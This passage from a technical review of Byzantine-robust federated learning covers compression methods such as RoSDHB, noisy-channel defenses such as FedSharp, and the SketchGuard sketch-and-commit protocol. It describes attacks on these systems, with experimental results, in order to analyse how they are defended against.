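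*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) proposes RoSDHB. The server draws a random set of coordinates each round, and all clients send those same coordinates. In the example, every honest client then sends a 10 in the same place, so the median there is 10 and identical vectors stay identical. Each message still has a squared error of 90, but the error is the same for all honest clients, so it no longer hides attackers. The server smooths out this error over time by keeping a momentum vector for each client and aggregating those vectors. Knowing the coordinates doesn't help an attacker, because the server uses only the numbers it receives.

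Gupta and colleagues compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, using ten honest clients, one or three attackers, and the trimmed mean as the aggregator. Under the IPM attack, with clients sending at most 10% of the coordinates, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy on MNIST and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, where clients sent at least a quarter of the coordinates, RoSDHB reached over 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE around 44%. When the MNIST data was strongly non-IID, RoSDHB still reached 93.7%, while Byz-DASHA-PAGE fell to 71.9%.

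The theory behind RoSDHB is less impressive than these results. The proof requires a learning rate of at most *k*/(23,200*dL*), where *L* is the largest curvature of the loss, but Gupta and colleagues tuned the rate by trial. The proof also assumes that each client computes its gradient on all its data, but clients in the CIFAR-10 runs did not. When attackers are few and clients are many, Byz-DASHA-PAGE is faster in theory than RoSDHB under strong compression.

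Other server methods allow different compressors. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets clients send only the largest entries of a correction to their momentum, and proves that the final error can still match the best order achievable without compression. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) uses two layers of momentum for a similar purpose.

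Clients can also multiply their gradients by a random matrix that mixes all the coordinates. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) explains why this suits rules that compare vectors. If a vector has only one nonzero coordinate, a client that sends a random 10% of the coordinates misses it 90% of the time, and the vector seems to have length zero. A random matrix approximately preserves lengths and distances with high probability, and the number of values the client must send depends on the desired accuracy but not on *d*. *Beyond Trade-offs* (2025) proves that many robust rules stay robust after such a projection, with a different constant κ. Shestakov et al.'s method, however, relies on a trusted server that scores each client against the server's own gradient, much as FLTrust does.

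### What the repairs need from a server

Nodes can easily share the same choice of coordinates without a server. Gupta and colleagues point out that a common random seed can replace the server's announcement. Neighbors in DFL could also agree on a seed.

The stored vectors are harder to replace. Byz-DASHA-PAGE and RoSDHB keep a vector for every client at the server. In DFL, each client would need to keep one for every neighbor. With 299 neighbors and the 240 MB model, this takes 72 GB, the same amount that made DeMoA impractical. A Byzantine client could also send different corrections to different neighbors, so their estimates for that client would differ.

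Both proofs also rely on the server sending every client the same model. Honest clients with similar data then compute similar gradients, so their estimates become close once the compression noise is gone. In DFL, honest models already differ at the start of a round, so even without compression noise, attackers could disguise malicious updates as normal variation between clients.

### Noise in the channel

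Like compression, poor radio links make honest models look different when they arrive. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies 100 clients in a one-way ring, where each client sends its model to several of the clients after it. Every parameter arrives with a random error of standard deviation σ = 0.01.

These errors build up, since each client starts from noisy copies of models that other clients also built from noisy copies. Local training gradually corrects them, so a model carries the noise of roughly its last 1/(2η*h*) hops, where η is the learning rate and *h* the curvature of the loss. If each client averages *q* received models, the noise variance settles at about

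$$v^* \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2q\,\eta h}$$

In the experiments, the learning rate fell from 0.03 to about 0.0019 over 500 rounds. With *h* = 1, the value that Sinha and colleagues use, a model carries the noise of about 17 hops at first and 267 at the end. By the end, the noise in a client that starts from a single received model would have a standard deviation of 0.16 in each parameter, 16 times that of one link. Averaging 33 models reduces this to 0.03.

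Attackers can exploit the noise by sending models that have less of it than honest ones. Sinha and colleagues describe a "hidden attack", in which a Byzantine client sends the average of the honest models with a large change to one parameter. Averaging removes most of the noise, so this model often has a lower loss than any honest one, and a client that selects the model with the lowest loss tends to choose it.

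FedSharp defends against up to *b* attackers. Each client keeps the latest models from the 2*b* clients before it, so at least *b* of them are honest. For each model, the client measures how far every parameter is from the coordinate-wise median of these models, then divides the largest deviation by the root-mean-square deviation. For the MNIST model, pure noise gives a ratio of about 5 and a change to a single parameter gives up to 300, so a threshold of 12 separates them easily. The client discards models above the threshold and averages the *b* remaining models with the lowest loss on its own data.

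With 33 attackers, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 29.4% to 38.1% for Basil, an older method that starts from the single model with the lowest loss. When attackers sent random vectors, Basil rejected all the malicious models but still declined, and it did much the same with no attackers. Most of FedSharp's advantage in that test therefore comes from averaging out the noise. This averaging requires more communication, since a FedSharp client receives 66 models per round and a Basil client receives ten. The tests covered only random vectors and the hidden attack. Sinha and colleagues also caution that one of their smaller differences on CIFAR-10 is not significant because it comes from a single run.

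### Compressing the comparison instead of the model

SketchGuard, the method of Rangwala and colleagues, compresses models for comparison but averages them in full. A filter like BALANCE uses only the distance between two models to make its decision, so clients first exchange short sketches. Each client then downloads full models only from neighbors whose sketches look acceptable.

The sketch is a Count Sketch. It assigns each parameter at random to one of a small number of buckets, gives it a random sign, and adds up the signed values in each bucket. For example, suppose a model has four parameters and the sketch has two buckets, with

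$$s_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad s_2 = x_3 - x_4$$

A client with the model (3, 1, 2, 5) then has the sketch (4, −3), and a neighbor with (4, 2, 2, 5) has (6, −3). The squared distance is 2 between the models but 4 between the sketches. If the first two parameters had been assigned opposite signs, the estimate would have been 0, and if they had landed in different buckets, it would have been 2. Over all the random choices, the estimate averages exactly 2, and it becomes more precise with more buckets.

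In their main experiments, Rangwala and colleagues used 400 buckets for a model of 833,967 parameters. Each sketch was 1.6 KB, about 0.05% of the 3.3 MB model, and its distance estimates had a relative standard deviation of about 9%.

But suppose the neighbor adds 100 to the first parameter of (3, 1, 2, 5) and subtracts 100 from the second. Its model is now (103, −99, 2, 5), which is 141 away from the original, but its sketch is still (4, −3).

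### The trouble with a public sketch

Any linear map *A* from *d* numbers to a smaller number *k* has such blind spots. The vectors that it maps to zero fill a space of at least *d* − *k* dimensions, which here means at least 833,567 of the 833,967. An attacker that knows the map can take an acceptable model *w*, choose a vector *v* from this space, and send *w* + *Mv* for any number *M*:

$$A(w+Mv) = Aw + M\,Av = Aw$$

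The attack works even if the attacker reports its sketch correctly. Random matrices are no safer, because their accuracy guarantee holds only for vectors chosen without knowledge of the matrix.

Rangwala and colleagues prove that this lets an attacker move a client's model arbitrarily far if the client trusts the sketch. They also prove that downloading and checking the full model keeps the client safe, but the client then has to download every malicious model in every round, so it receives slightly more data than it would without sketches. The server methods described above avoid this tradeoff because the server trains on the compressed messages themselves. A SketchGuard client instead averages full models, and the sketch contains almost no information about most directions in which those models can differ.

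In experiments where attackers knew the sketch in advance and made up 40% of clients, clients that trusted the sketch had an error of 0.979 on EMNIST, no better than guessing. Clients that checked the full models did as well as with BALANCE but saved no traffic.

### Three rules that close the gaps

SketchGuard gets around this dilemma by controlling when attackers learn the sketch. A round works as follows:

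1. Each client trains its model and sends its neighbors a commitment, a hash of the model combined with a secret random number. The hash reveals nothing about the model, but the client can't change the model afterwards without being caught.
2. Once the clients have exchanged commitments, they obtain a random seed that fixes the buckets and signs for this round. It can come from a public source of random numbers, or the clients can generate it together.
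3. The clients compute and exchange sketches, and each client applies the filter's distance test to them.
4. Each client downloads the full models of the neighbors that passed. It checks that each model matches its commitment, produces the sketch that the neighbor reported, and passes the filter's original test.
5. The client averages the models that passed everything. If there are none, it keeps its own model, which settles a case that BALANCE's formula leaves undefined.

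The repeated distance test guards against errors in the sketch's distance estimates. If a sketch estimates squared distances to within 15%, it can misjudge only models between 86% and 116% of the acceptance radius. When attackers placed their models at 105% of the radius, just outside BALANCE's limit, 17.6% of them passed the sketch test. Without the repeated test, this raised the error on EMNIST from 0.292 to 0.682, while the error under the full protocol stayed at 0.292. At 120% of the radius, no malicious model passed the sketch test.

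The commitment keeps attackers from designing a model to exploit what the sketch fails to detect, since they have to choose the model before anyone knows the seed. Without the commitment, the second test still protects the result, but attackers can force a download on every link in every round.

A malicious client can still commit to a harmful model and then report a false sketch, such as a copy of the receiver's own. The receiver discovers this after downloading the model and bans the sender for the rest of training. On EMNIST, false sketches caused 5,553 useless downloads per run without the ban, which eliminated the saving in communication. With the ban, there were 159, one for each link between a malicious and an honest client.

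An honest client could also be banned for a rounding difference, because computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. Clients with different hardware would therefore need to compute sketches in a way that always gives the same result. No honest client was banned in the experiments.

Attackers can still waste some downloads. If an attacker adds a large number to one parameter and subtracts it from another, the change disappears from the sketch whenever both parameters land in the same bucket with the same sign. With 400 buckets, the probability of this is 1/800, and it happened in 20 of 16,660 attempts. An attacker can also prepare several models, commit to different ones with different neighbors, and exploit those that happen to pass the sketch test. With 16 candidates, 66% of attempts passed. The second distance test kept the error at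 about 0.29 in both cases. Taking the median of five sketches eliminated the first kind of wasted download and cut the second to 34%.

Rangwala and colleagues repeated some of these attacks with a different sketch, a random selection of coordinates drawn after the commitments. More than half of the malicious models at 105% of the radius then passed the first test, which agrees with Shestakov and colleagues' finding that selected coordinates give a poor estimate of a vector's length. The error rose to 0.858 without the second test but stayed at 0.293 with it, so a worse sketch wastes more bandwidth without making the protocol less safe.

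### What the theorems add

Every model that a SketchGuard client averages would also have passed the original filter, so the filter's limit on how far neighbors can move the client still applies. The sketch size doesn't appear in any of the convergence bounds. The only harm the sketch can do is exclude honest neighbors whose models lie near the edge of the filter's radius, which would weaken the network of honest clients.

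Rangwala and colleagues also go beyond the theorems for BALANCE, which assume IID data and treat honest neighbors as a disturbance. Their bounds include a term for non-IID data. One theorem tracks the average of the honest models, in which the exchanges between honest clients cancel out. The lasting error from aggregation then depends on the weight of the accepted malicious models, and a separate term grows when the honest clients are poorly connected.

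This theorem needs stronger assumptions. The links on which honest clients accept each other must connect all of them in every round, and both ends of a link must use the same weight. By default, SketchGuard weights neighbors as BALANCE does, which doesn't ensure equal weights, so the theorem doesn't cover the default version. Runs with symmetric weights gave errors similar to the default's.

### What SketchGuard saves

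Rangwala and colleagues tested SketchGuard on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST as well as in the EMNIST setup described earlier, which had 50 clients, 30% of them malicious. FEMNIST is a version of the handwriting data in which each client holds one person's writing. Each client had about 15 neighbors in a random network. SketchGuard's test error was within 0.003 of BALANCE's under every attack. In the six standard attacks, the sketches led to the same decisions as the full models every time. They explain that neither the honest models nor the models sent in those attacks came near the acceptance radius, so the cases were easy to decide and the agreement doesn't show that the sketch is exact.

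Combining SketchGuard with SCCLIP again caused almost no change in error, but SCCLIP had to be modified to reject any neighbor outside its clipping radius. This change removes the feature that let ClippedGossip learn from honest clients with unusual data.

If a client accepts *A* of its *N* neighbors, the data it receives as a fraction of BALANCE's is

$$\frac{s}{m}+\frac{A}{N}$$

where *s* is the size of a sketch with its commitment and *m* that of a model. The first term is about 0.0005, so the saving is almost exactly the share of neighbors that the filter rejects. With 30% malicious clients, SketchGuard moved 0.70 times as many bytes as BALANCE when the filter rejected the attackers. Under ALIE and IPM, whose models the filter accepted at these settings, it saved nothing. It also saves nothing when there is no attack. If most neighbors are honest and the filter accepts them, the saving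 can never exceed one half.

SketchGuard therefore saves traffic only on attackers the filter already makes harmless. Attackers that stay inside BALANCE's radius do as much damage as before, and clients still download their models in full. A filter that wrongly rejects honest neighbors would also reduce traffic, so a large saving isn't necessarily a good sign.

If the client with 299 neighbors and a 240 MB model rejects half its neighbors, it downloads 36 GB instead of 72 GB. At 50 megabits per second, this shortens the round from 191 minutes to 95. Checking hashes and recomputing sketches raises the computing time from 25 to 89 seconds, which is a small increase compared with the download time saved. Rangwala and colleagues measured these computing times on a single machine and did not train a model of that size.

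The test of whole rounds used 20 clients, 12 with simulated slow connections (10 megabits per second for uploads) and eight on fast cloud machines. It also included relays. Because a commitment identifies a model, a client can get a copy from a cloud neighbor that already has it instead of from the slow client that trained it. The table gives seconds per round with 30% malicious clients.

| Network | BALANCE | BALANCE with relays | SketchGuard | SketchGuard with relays |
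|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse random | 28.7 | 27.2 | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| Every cloud machine linked to all clients | 41.8 | 8.1 | 34.4 | 6.0 |

On the second network, relays account for most of the improvement, and they work without sketches. Sketches matter more on the sparse network, but times varied by three to six seconds between runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. All the relays were honest, but a malicious relay could withhold a model and make clients wait for a timeout before asking the model's owner for it.

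Without an attack, SketchGuard's rounds took 1.21 times as long as BALANCE's. Clients must wait for all commitments before exchanging sketches, and because no models are rejected, SketchGuard can't offset the delay by skipping their transfer. Relays reduced the ratio to 0.98. A fixed schedule for the random seed also removes the wait, but late clients miss the round. With a new seed every 20 seconds, 23% of commitments arrived too late on these links.

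Rounding each parameter to eight bits saves more traffic than sketches do. It cut BALANCE's traffic to 25% of the original, with or without attackers, and combining it with SketchGuard cut traffic to 17%. In SketchGuard, the rounding changed the test error by at most 0.003. Rounding adds far less noise than sending a random quarter of the coordinates, which also cuts traffic to about a quarter but causes an error 1.7 times as long as the vector itself. If the levels are evenly spaced, rounding to eight bits changes each parameter by well under 1% of the largest value in its block. Honest models therefore stay close together, and attackers gain almost no extra room to deviate.

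### Other decentralized methods

Rangwala and colleagues list no earlier decentralized method that screens neighbors using compressed models. The closest method is RED-SEGA, from *Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In each step, a client computes only a few coordinates of its gradient and uses them to update a running estimate of the rest. This resembles the corrections in Byz-DASHA-PAGE, but it happens inside each client. It is meant to save computation and reduce gradient noise, not to shorten the messages between clients.

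The reduced noise helps clients resist attackers, and RED-SEGA replaces the plain average with a robust rule that limits the influence of neighbors whose values are far from a client's own. Hu and colleagues proved that RED-SEGA converges for strongly convex problems even when links come and go at random, provided the honest clients are connected on average. They tested it on a least-squares problem and on sharpening blurred images, where there is little data but many unknowns.
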